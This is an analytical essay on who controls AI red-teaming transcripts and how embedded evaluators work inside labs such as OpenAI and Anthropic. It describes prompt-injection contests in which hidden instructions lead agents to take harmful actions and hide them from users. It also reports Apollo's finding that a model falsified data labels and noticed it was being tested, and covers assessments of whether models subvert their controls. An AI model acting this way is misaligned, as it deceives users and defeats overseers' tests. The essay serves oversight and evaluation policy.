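Gray Swan holds the private scenarios behind its cheating test and the attacks that contestants submit on its site. Its terms largely determine who else can see those attacks. The record of one attempt, called an attack transcript, contains the tester's input, the model's output and, if someone judged the attempt, the verdict.

### From the tester to the lab

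*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. A contestant wrote an instruction to be hidden in an email, file or web page, and the site passed it to an AI agent working on an ordinary task. The contestant saw what the agent did and could then ask for a verdict on the attack. In most of the 41 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether its final answer hid the action from the user. After removing duplicates, Gray Swan had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 requests for a verdict and 8,648 successful attacks.

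Each partner lab then received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while Britain's AISI and the American CAISI received everything. The public received 95 attacks. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests and to advise on future contests.

The paper's lead authors work at Gray Swan, and their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both institutes. Many of the organisations with privileged access to the data therefore helped write the paper, and readers without that access have much less data to check it against.

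### Five rights over a transcript

Who formally owns a transcript matters less than who may keep it, train AI on it, share it with other labs, publish it or have it deleted. Under Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), users own what they type, and under HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), the company claims no ownership of testers' submissions. But both companies take broad licences to use the material.

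| Right | Gray Swan contest | Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | HackerOne's standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | Gray Swan and its partners, irrevocably | Anthropic, indefinitely | HackerOne and its customer, permanently |
| Train on it | Gray Swan and its partners, though Gray Swan has promised not to train its defences on one contest's attacks | Anthropic | HackerOne under the contract, though it has promised not to train generative AI on confidential data |
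| Share it with other labs | Gray Swan and its partners | Anthropic | HackerOne and its customer, within confidentiality limits |
| Publish it | Gray Swan and its partners; the tester after a waiting period | Anthropic; the tester only with Anthropic's consent | Depends on the customer's own policy |
| Have it deleted | No right for the tester | No right for the tester | No right for the tester |

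Privacy law may still let testers ask a company to delete personal details, but these terms give them no way to withdraw an attack.

In June 2025, Gray Swan's contest terms let the company "and its partners" use and share an entry for any purpose. The terms didn't define "partner", so contestants couldn't tell which labs the licence covered. Gray Swan redesigned the site in October 2026 and may have changed the terms since.

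Gray Swan added two rules for its 2025 contest with AISI, the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Contestants had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the event, and Gray Swan promised not to train its defences on those attacks. The promise doesn't cover Shade, the attacking tool that Gray Swan trains on contest strategies.

Labs' own bounties are more restrictive. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which concentrates on biological threats, pays up to $35,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets a model to break its rules across many different requests. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They also can't disclose the test questions or details of the safeguards. Anthropic may use, share and publish everything they submit, including for model development.

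Anthropic treats ordinary security flaws differently. Under its bounty for software bugs, it supports researchers' right to publish what they find, provided they agree on the timing with the company. Some difference is justified because a patch usually closes a software bug, whereas a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude might still work on another lab's model. But Anthropic's rule for jailbreaks applies to every fixed jailbreak, including any that no longer work on any model.

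OpenAI also runs a bounty for biological jailbreaks, which it made permanent in July 2026. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers up to $50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. The July announcement doesn't mention who may train on the material or how long OpenAI may keep it, so testers can learn this only from the private agreement, if it covers these points.

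HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, promises more in public than in its contract. After researchers asked whether their reports were training its AI agents, its chief executive, Kara Sprague, denied that the company trains generative AI on their submissions, according to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*. *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026) repeats the promise for all confidential customer and researcher data. But HackerOne's *General Terms and Conditions* (2024) allow the company to use confidential information, which includes testers' submissions, "to train AI models", as long as this doesn't disclose the information to unauthorised outsiders.

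HackerOne may be keeping its promise, but a tester who wanted to enforce it would have to rely on a blog post, and the contract permits the opposite. The contract also limits HackerOne's liability to a tester to $1,000. Changing one clause would make the contract match the promise.

### Why labs and evaluators want the transcripts

A lab can train a safety filter on successful attacks and similar-looking harmless requests so that the filter learns to tell them apart. This is one reason labs pay for contests. Reflection, which develops the Beam model, is helping to sponsor a Gray Swan bounty to improve future models and safeguards, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

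Transcripts also show which weaknesses models share. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. CAISI reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the reverse. A lab with a less robust model could therefore learn a lot from attacks on its rivals' more robust models, but the sharing rules don't give it those attacks.

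Among the organisations named in the sharing plan, only Gray Swan and the two government institutes can compare attacks across all the closed models. This gives Gray Swan a commercial advantage. The company promises labs that its *Test Safety at Scale* service will test against "attacks that haven't been published yet", so the service loses value as Gray Swan publishes more attacks.

Outsiders need transcripts to check a published score. In the contest, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, but successes equalled 12.8% of the number of verdict requests, because contestants often tried an attack several times before submitting it. Both figures are correct, but someone who has only the successful attacks can't calculate either.

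The verdicts also involve judgement. The AI judge scored an agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and an attack had to score above 7 on all of them to count as a success. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold from experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. With the full transcripts, another researcher could set the threshold at 6 or 8 and see whether the models' ranking changed. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a different threshold probably wouldn't reverse the order of those two, but it might reorder the models in between.

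### How much do red-teamers publish?

Early exercises released much of what they collected. In 2022 Anthropic published nearly 39,000 transcripts of people attacking its models. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, visitors tested models from several labs, and the organisers later released more than 17,000 conversations. In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, teams tried to extract secrets that other teams had hidden behind defences. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) released more than 137,000 conversations from the contest.

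Gray Swan runs larger contests but has released far less from them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark of 4,700 attacks selected from the 2025 contest with AISI. Its authors intended to keep the benchmark as a private leaderboard.

| Exercise | Size | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Nearly 39,000 transcripts | The transcripts |
| DEF CON, 2023 | More than 17,000 conversations | The conversations |
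| SaTML, 2024 | More than 137,000 conversations | The conversations |
| Gray Swan and AISI, 2025 | 1.8 million attempts | Results, with the 4,700-attack benchmark private |
| Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest, reported in 2026 | 271,588 attempts | 95 attacks and the testing software |

The sizes aren't strictly comparable, since one conversation can contain several attempts. But the 95 published attacks are 1.1% of the successful ones, and Gray Swan chose them partly because they are harmless to most users. The attacks worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but failed against every closed model, so nobody can use them to check the scores of Claude or Gemini.

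There is a strong reason to keep an attack secret while it still works, because someone who downloaded it could use it against people whose agents read their email or edit their code. The early releases were less risky, because the models of 2022 could do much less damage than today's agents, and the SaTML contestants were stealing secrets planted for a game. The SaTML organisers also had no sponsor's product to protect. Coefficient Giving paid for the prizes, and the European Union and the German government helped fund the work.

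Publishing Gray Swan's attacks is probably less dangerous than their success rates suggest. Contestants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, information a real attacker would usually have to find out separately. Models also change quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists six rounds of the prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, and Dziemian and colleagues describe attacks on old models as increasingly irrelevant.

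That is a reason for Gray Swan to delay publishing an attack until it no longer works on any widely used model. Gray Swan could check this by rerunning old attacks in each new round. The universal strategies would have to stay private longer because they exploit weaknesses that many models share. For now, Gray Swan offers to run its full benchmark of 2,679 attacks for researchers who ask. This lets them test a new model while the attacks stay private, but they can't examine the attacks, and Gray Swan can refuse their requests.

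### How a private test reaches the lab

Evaluators have the opposite problem with their private test questions, which they want to keep from labs. A lab that hosts its own model can record every question, as with Scale AI's private rankings. The lab doesn't receive the answer key, but it can hire experts to write one. Unlike these evaluators, Arena deliberately shares its users' conversations with labs.

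One protection is a zero-retention contract, under which the lab processes each question and then discards it. According to Singh and Prins, HackerOne has such terms with its AI suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, which also agree not to train on its data. METR (2026) mentions zero-retention access to some public models. The evaluator can't see what happens on the lab's machines, so it still has to trust the lab to discard the questions. If a contract lets the lab keep requests that its misuse filters flag, the lab may store the questions about weapons and hacking that a safety evaluator most wants to protect.

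An evaluator can also keep some questions private and use each only once. With 300 questions, it could test three models on 100 each. Testing six models on 50 each would raise the standard error from 5 percentage points to about 7 for a model that gets half the questions right. Fresh questions protect the score even if the lab records everything, as long as the old questions don't reveal too much about the new ones. But readers then have to trust the evaluator that the questions are sound and that each batch is equally hard.

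It is hard to make separate batches of test scenarios equally difficult. The *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) benchmark has 10 scenarios for development and 21 held-out ones for the final test. In a trial of 50 contests per scenario, attackers won more than 70% of the time in seven of the held-out scenarios and never won in three. Two small batches drawn from such a set could give the same model very different scores.

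The trial used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. Evaluators can run such models on their own machines, so the questions never have to reach the developer. They can't do this with most frontier models, because the developers won't share the weights.

A secure computing environment is meant to protect both the lab and the evaluator. The lab loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions onto hardware that stops either from reading the other's material. The hardware can also produce a signed record of the software it ran. Both parties still need to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the software, and the evaluator needs some way to confirm that the lab loaded the model it sells.

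### METR's two security incidents

Evaluators ask labs to trust them with unreleased models and confidential records, so an evaluator can lose access after a security failure. Under the precautions METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers working on an evaluation may generate or see an unreleased model's outputs. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

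The first incident happened the following month. A METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents through an app on a personal cloud server. An AI tool had written much of the app, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and stole a key to METR's account for public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

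METR was slow to notice partly because it often runs very large tests, which made heavy use look normal. It also wasn't paying for the tokens, so it received no bill, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR says its investigation found nothing compromised beyond the one key, and an outside security firm, Calif, validated the findings.

In May, attackers who appeared to want access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their logins. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. A bug exposed unpublished evaluation data, and METR had mistakenly put some outputs from sensitive models in that database. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR closed the opening and paid a reward.

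The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing. METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or reached any private data, and considers it highly unlikely that they did. Sensitive transcripts could have been accessed in May, but METR believes nobody stole them. The evidence comes mainly from METR's own logs. METR has since expanded its logging, hired a security lead, and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

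METR showed its account of the incident to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes in response. The companies had a legitimate interest because the incident involved access to their models, but readers can't see which words changed.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor's breach was more serious. In spring 2026 attackers tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, affecting thousands of companies, including Mercor. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data.

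A leak site published material including internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The thieves reportedly took four terabytes of data, including database records and source code (Alger, 2026, *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*). Contractors soon filed at least seven class-action lawsuits. The breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*).

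It is less clear what the thieves learned about the labs. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, says the breach exposed AI training information and that Meta halted its work with Mercor. But AI Directory reported that Mercor did not answer detailed questions about whether anyone had taken customer or contractor data. None of these reports establishes that the thieves obtained private test questions. If they did, Mercor would have to replace the questions.

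The Mercor breach may also have helped outsiders to reach a restricted model. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from general release because it could find unknown flaws in software, but unauthorised users gained access to it. Tom's Hardware (2026) attributes this to knowledge from a data breach, and the security company Halborn (2026) links the access to the breach at Mercor.

Mercor and METR would both have had less to lose if they had kept fewer records online. Deleting old transcripts would limit the damage from a theft, but it would destroy the evidence other researchers need to check earlier results. Evaluators could instead move finished work to offline storage and set a date for deciding whether to publish or delete it.

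## What do evaluators gain and give up when they work inside a lab?

A lab that fears leaks can keep its models and records on its own machines and have embedded evaluators study them there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this allows deeper, more flexible and more secure assessments than testing a model remotely. In exchange, the evaluator accepts the lab's rules about whom to talk to and what to publish.

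### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its public release, when the lab's own staff may already have been using it for some time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during this internal use, when a model could start running on its own inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. The problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so in Apollo's view no test of the final version could have caught it.

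Many risks also depend on how the company works. A test of the model can't show whether the lab's monitoring covers every use of it, what staff do when they see worrying behaviour, or how much the lab's AI speeds up the lab's research. METR reported on the last of these questions at Anthropic in November 2026, and the report led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

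Models have also become better at noticing when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* describes a three-day test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in which Apollo could see the model's reasoning on two of the days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned in its reasoning or answers that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model showed so much awareness of testing and Apollo had so little time.

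Excluding the samples with such remarks would still leave a rate of only about 0.3%, if both figures described the same runs and all the falsified labels came from the half without a remark. But excluding them wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so, and evaluators can't learn in three days of testing how often this happens. An evaluator inside the lab can look at what the model did during ordinary work, when it had less reason to suspect a test, and compare copies of it saved at different points in training.

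### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In September 2026, as details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the public, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise on 12 September. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in support of embedding outside evaluators.

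The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which appeared three days later, recommended that labs start at once with assessments of the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. It also recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

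On 22 September, OpenAI published its own preferences for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they covered seven principles and four areas to assess. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. In October, Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for settling disputes, handling conflicts of interest and publishing results.

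| | Transluce | Apollo Research | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six weeks from early December | Four months, in two stages | First phase covers one training run | Continuing collaboration |
| Systems and staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Saved copies of the model and training, test and monitoring records from that run | Models' internal workings |
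| Money | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Generally charges labs market rates; OpenAI provides computing | Accepts no fee | A company in which Anthropic invested in 2025 |
| Control over personnel | OpenAI approves each person | OpenAI's protocol on conflicts and cooling-off periods | Same protocol | Same protocol |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request cuts of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI removes confidential information | OpenAI removes confidential information |
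| Appeal | OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's dispute protocol | Same protocol | Same protocol |
| Publication | One report, on released models only | Two reports, with limits on using staff conversations | Findings after redaction | Lessons as the work progresses |

### Transluce's unpaid six weeks

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. They can read the models' raw reasoning and use some of their own tools, but they need OpenAI's approval to see anything more. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

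Transluce takes no payment, so it has no fee to lose if OpenAI dislikes the report. But it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because they intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details. The pilot is also short and runs over Christmas and New Year.

At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about such models. This restriction matters because internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. It could also hide the most worrying findings. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceives its users, and OpenAI responded by keeping the model inside the company, OpenAI would have acted responsibly, but its decision would also prevent Transluce from publishing the finding.

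The rule has a precedent in the contracts OpenAI used before it had embedded evaluators. In excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, a model counted as non-public if the company had not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date. If the pilot uses the same definition, Transluce could publish some results once OpenAI releases the model. A lab can fairly keep an unannounced product secret for a while, but this rule sets no end date for a model that is never released.

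The full findings, including those on internal models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This is a real improvement over the 2025 contracts, which required OpenAI's written approval before an evaluator published anything. But every stage of the appeal still takes place within OpenAI or the foundation that controls it. In September, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter still chaired the committee.

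### Apollo's attestation rule and METR's choice of priorities

Apollo has more time and a larger subject. A team of six will assess whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will test four claims:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
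- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer mentioned that a team rewrote a test after a model failed it, Apollo could look for the old version of the test and publish what it found. If the old version no longer existed, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to formally attest to the change. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer had said.

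Such a rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or careless remark, and it pushes Apollo to find better evidence than hearsay. But it works badly for things companies don't write down, such as pressure to finish a test before a launch. Readers would also struggle to interpret a refusal, because OpenAI might decline to confirm a story that was false, true but confidential, or embarrassing.

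METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities for studying that run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more, within the access and resources OpenAI has agreed to provide. METR therefore has considerable design authority over the assessment, while OpenAI keeps infrastructure authority.

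Choosing the largest run was a fairly good rule because it left OpenAI less room to pick a flattering one than a vaguer rule, such as choosing a "representative" run, would have. But METR's findings on one run may not apply to others, particularly if OpenAI has since changed its methods.

### Redactions and repairs before publication

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even when it is the basis for a conclusion. Readers might then see the conclusion without the facts they need to judge it. Apollo and Transluce can both say publicly when redactions have affected their reports, which at least warns readers that something important is missing. Readers learn much more from a specific warning, such as "We removed two of five experiments supporting this conclusion", than from "some evidence is confidential".

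OpenAI wants time for repairs, and a company does need to fix a security hole before an evaluator describes it in public. But if the report appears after the repair and describes only the repaired system, readers won't learn how well the company managed the risk before then.

METR handled this well when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger from AI that automates research and development. Anthropic was preparing changes to that section, so METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the text it first received and one that anticipated the changes. An appendix described the review process and the differences between the two versions, and METR recommended that readers use the original. Embedded evaluators could do the same with a lab's systems by recording what they found on arrival, what the lab then changed and when.

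### How the agreements measure up to the five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter sets five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so Transluce has accepted terms that fall short of conditions it helped to promote, though it has been open about the most obvious shortfall. Several other signatories also run evaluation organisations that could gain work if labs adopted the conditions. Many others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are academics with no such business.

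To meet the condition on independence, evaluators must not be controlled by labs or have other significant business with them. They must also keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. METR and Transluce come closest, since neither is taking a fee from OpenAI. Apollo would fall short if OpenAI became a major customer for its monitoring product. Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, has the weakest claim to independence.

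Bak-Coleman doubts that any of these organisations is "meaningfully independent", the Forum's phrase, because their staff and donors have ties to the industry. The letter's narrower test covers ownership by the labs, business with them and payment from them, but has no specific rule about donors who hold lab shares.

The Forum also wants labs to embed several organisations with different expertise, across a range of important risks. OpenAI does well on the number of organisations but less well on the range of risks. All four work mainly on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so the first phase largely leaves out the risk that a released model could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators should also be able to explain how their conclusions differ. Apollo, METR and Transluce will all report on alignment, but each has different material, so a disagreement between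 them may be hard to interpret.

On transparency, the letter allows only time-limited redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI may ask Transluce to cut any "other non-public information", which could cover far more. The ban on publishing results about internal models also breaks this condition. Transluce's arrangement comes closer to meeting the letter's call for direct communication with company boards, because Transluce can contact the Safety and Security Committee directly. Apollo's agreement has the clearest protection against cuts made to avoid embarrassment, but its attestation rule limits what Apollo can publish from interviews. METR and Goodfire may also publish only after OpenAI has removed confidential information, and how close they come to the letter's standard will depend on how much that term covers.

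The condition on retaliation covers lawsuits and funding. A lab should not punish an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator should be confident that its funding will continue if it reaches one. The terms Transluce lists include no protection from lawsuits. Donors pay for Transluce's and METR's work, so OpenAI can't punish either by withholding a fee. Apollo and Goodfire would be more exposed because of the fees Apollo usually charges and any income Goodfire earns from OpenAI.

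OpenAI could still refuse to invite any of the four back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a lab from using the prospect of future access to influence current work. The open letter would help only if its ban on retaliation covered a decision not to renew an agreement, and a lab could easily give another reason for that decision. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators with the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so a plant's owner can't end their access by letting a contract expire.

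None of the agreements meets the last condition, access equivalent to that of the lab's highly privileged employees. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo works under "scoped rules of access". METR can study its chosen run in depth but can't move freely to another. Goodfire's researchers will see inside the models, but the letter also asks for access to relevant data, physical spaces and candid conversations with staff. OpenAI has called this a first phase, so it could still meet the condition later.

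### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic's choice of Accenture tests the independence condition in a different way. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture therefore makes money when its clients buy Anthropic's products and need help with them. A harsh public finding about Claude's safety could make those sales harder.

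This seems to be the kind of "other significant commercial business" the Forum wants to exclude. Anthropic's ban on evaluators holding its equity wouldn't cover it, because Accenture can profit from Anthropic's growth without owning shares. Accenture's similar work for OpenAI could partly offset its incentive to favor Anthropic, but the two relationships together would still give it a reason to avoid findings that made customers nervous about AI agents in general.

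Accenture does have some advantages. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, whereas losing access to a major lab could badly damage a small evaluator. It also has long experience examining how big companies manage their systems, which may prepare it better for reviewing internal procedures than for testing whether a model is deceptive.

Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. In Accenture's case, that depends partly on how much revenue Accenture earns from work involving Claude and whether anyone on its evaluation team also sells or supports Claude. The two companies could disclose both facts. Accenture could also keep the team's pay and promotions separate from the joint business group. Without such separation, its evaluations would be more useful as advice to Anthropic than as assurance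 to the public.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics of OpenAI's programme complain mainly that it gives evaluators much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

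None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Von Arx considers this a glaring omission. Messages might show that staff raised a concern that never reached a formal document, and evaluators can't ask for records of a concern they don't know about. OpenAI has good reasons not to open every conversation, since some will contain personal matters or customers' information. But it could give evaluators access to the channels used by the teams they are assessing, or let them search those channels for particular subjects.

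Firings at OpenAI have made the limits on conversation look worse. By 9 October the company had fired three safety employees, amid accusations that researchers had shared information with METR. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

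Korbak knew from experience what outside investigators needed, though former employees may resent the company that fired them. An AI company is entitled to enforce confidentiality, and an employee can't decide alone which secrets to share. But the dismissals could make other staff nervous about talking to an evaluator, especially without explicit permission. The Forum's condition on retaliation doesn't solve this, because it protects only the evaluators. Employees would need a similar promise that they could answer an embedded evaluator's questions without risking their jobs.

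Koch (2026), who has worked inside a frontier lab and helps whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of leaving labs to police themselves. An embedded evaluator is only a partial remedy if the lab chooses which employees the evaluator can hear from.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

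OpenAI's point about standards is only partly convincing. The field had no settled rules for embedding evaluators, but OpenAI had received detailed proposals from the Forum and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* two months earlier. Its stronger argument is that it signed these agreements voluntarily and that they give evaluators much more than most outsiders had before. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme for that reason but judges that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. A lab can reasonably start with a pilot, but "employee-level access" has a fairly plain meaning, and it would normally include talking to colleagues without asking permission first.

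### Does access produce evidence?

Generous access alone would not make an evaluation informative. Apollo, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and its evaluation was inconclusive. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the labs' commitments produce useful results.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluations around specific safety claims that an evaluator can confirm or refute. The lab states a claim, such as that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The evaluator identifies the records and experiments needed to test the claim, and reports publicly on whether the evidence supports it. This makes missing access easier to notice, because readers can compare the evidence needed with the evidence the evaluator saw. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations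 "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions.

By early December Apollo was in a public dispute with OpenAI over the scope of its assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

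The two sides may partly be describing different stages of the work. In its November announcement, OpenAI promised several kinds of material for the first stage, including selected models, training data and monitoring systems, but left much of the later access undefined. If Meinke is right, though, Apollo could hardly assess the four claims it set out to test, because one part of one model's training contains no evidence about how other models behaved while staff were using them.

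Even the claim about training would be hard to support. If training had ten parts and one of them rewarded subversion, an evaluator who inspected one part at random would have a 90% chance of missing the problem, and one who inspected five would have a 50% chance. Finding the bad part would refute OpenAI's claim, but an evaluator who found nothing wrong in one part would know little about the other nine. The chance of missing the problem could be even higher if the lab chose which part to show.

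Apollo had called its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. That right let readers learn of the disagreement less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, before any report appeared, but it did not give Apollo the missing material. To get it, Apollo would need an agreement that specified, before work began, which records each claim required, and someone outside OpenAI who could decide whether the company had supplied them.

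## Does it change the findings when the tested company pays?

Apollo generally charges labs for its evaluations, yet it publicly criticised OpenAI's terms. Taking fees therefore doesn't always stop an evaluator from criticising a lab, but one dispute can't show how often paid evaluators soften their findings. Researchers have studied this in fields with a longer history, and the strongest evidence comes from an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India.

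### The Gujarat pollution experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But factories and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

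Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Of the 473 factories in the experiment, 240 went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, which the researchers had picked at random, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
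- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings.

The colleges also took repeat readings at some of the factories that paid their own auditors, which showed how accurate the old system was. The table gives the results for particulate matter (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

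| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

Auditors paid by the factories reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard. The new system cut that to about 5%.

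About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new system, and the dirtiest factories had improved most. The factories had good reason to take an accurate report seriously, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment.

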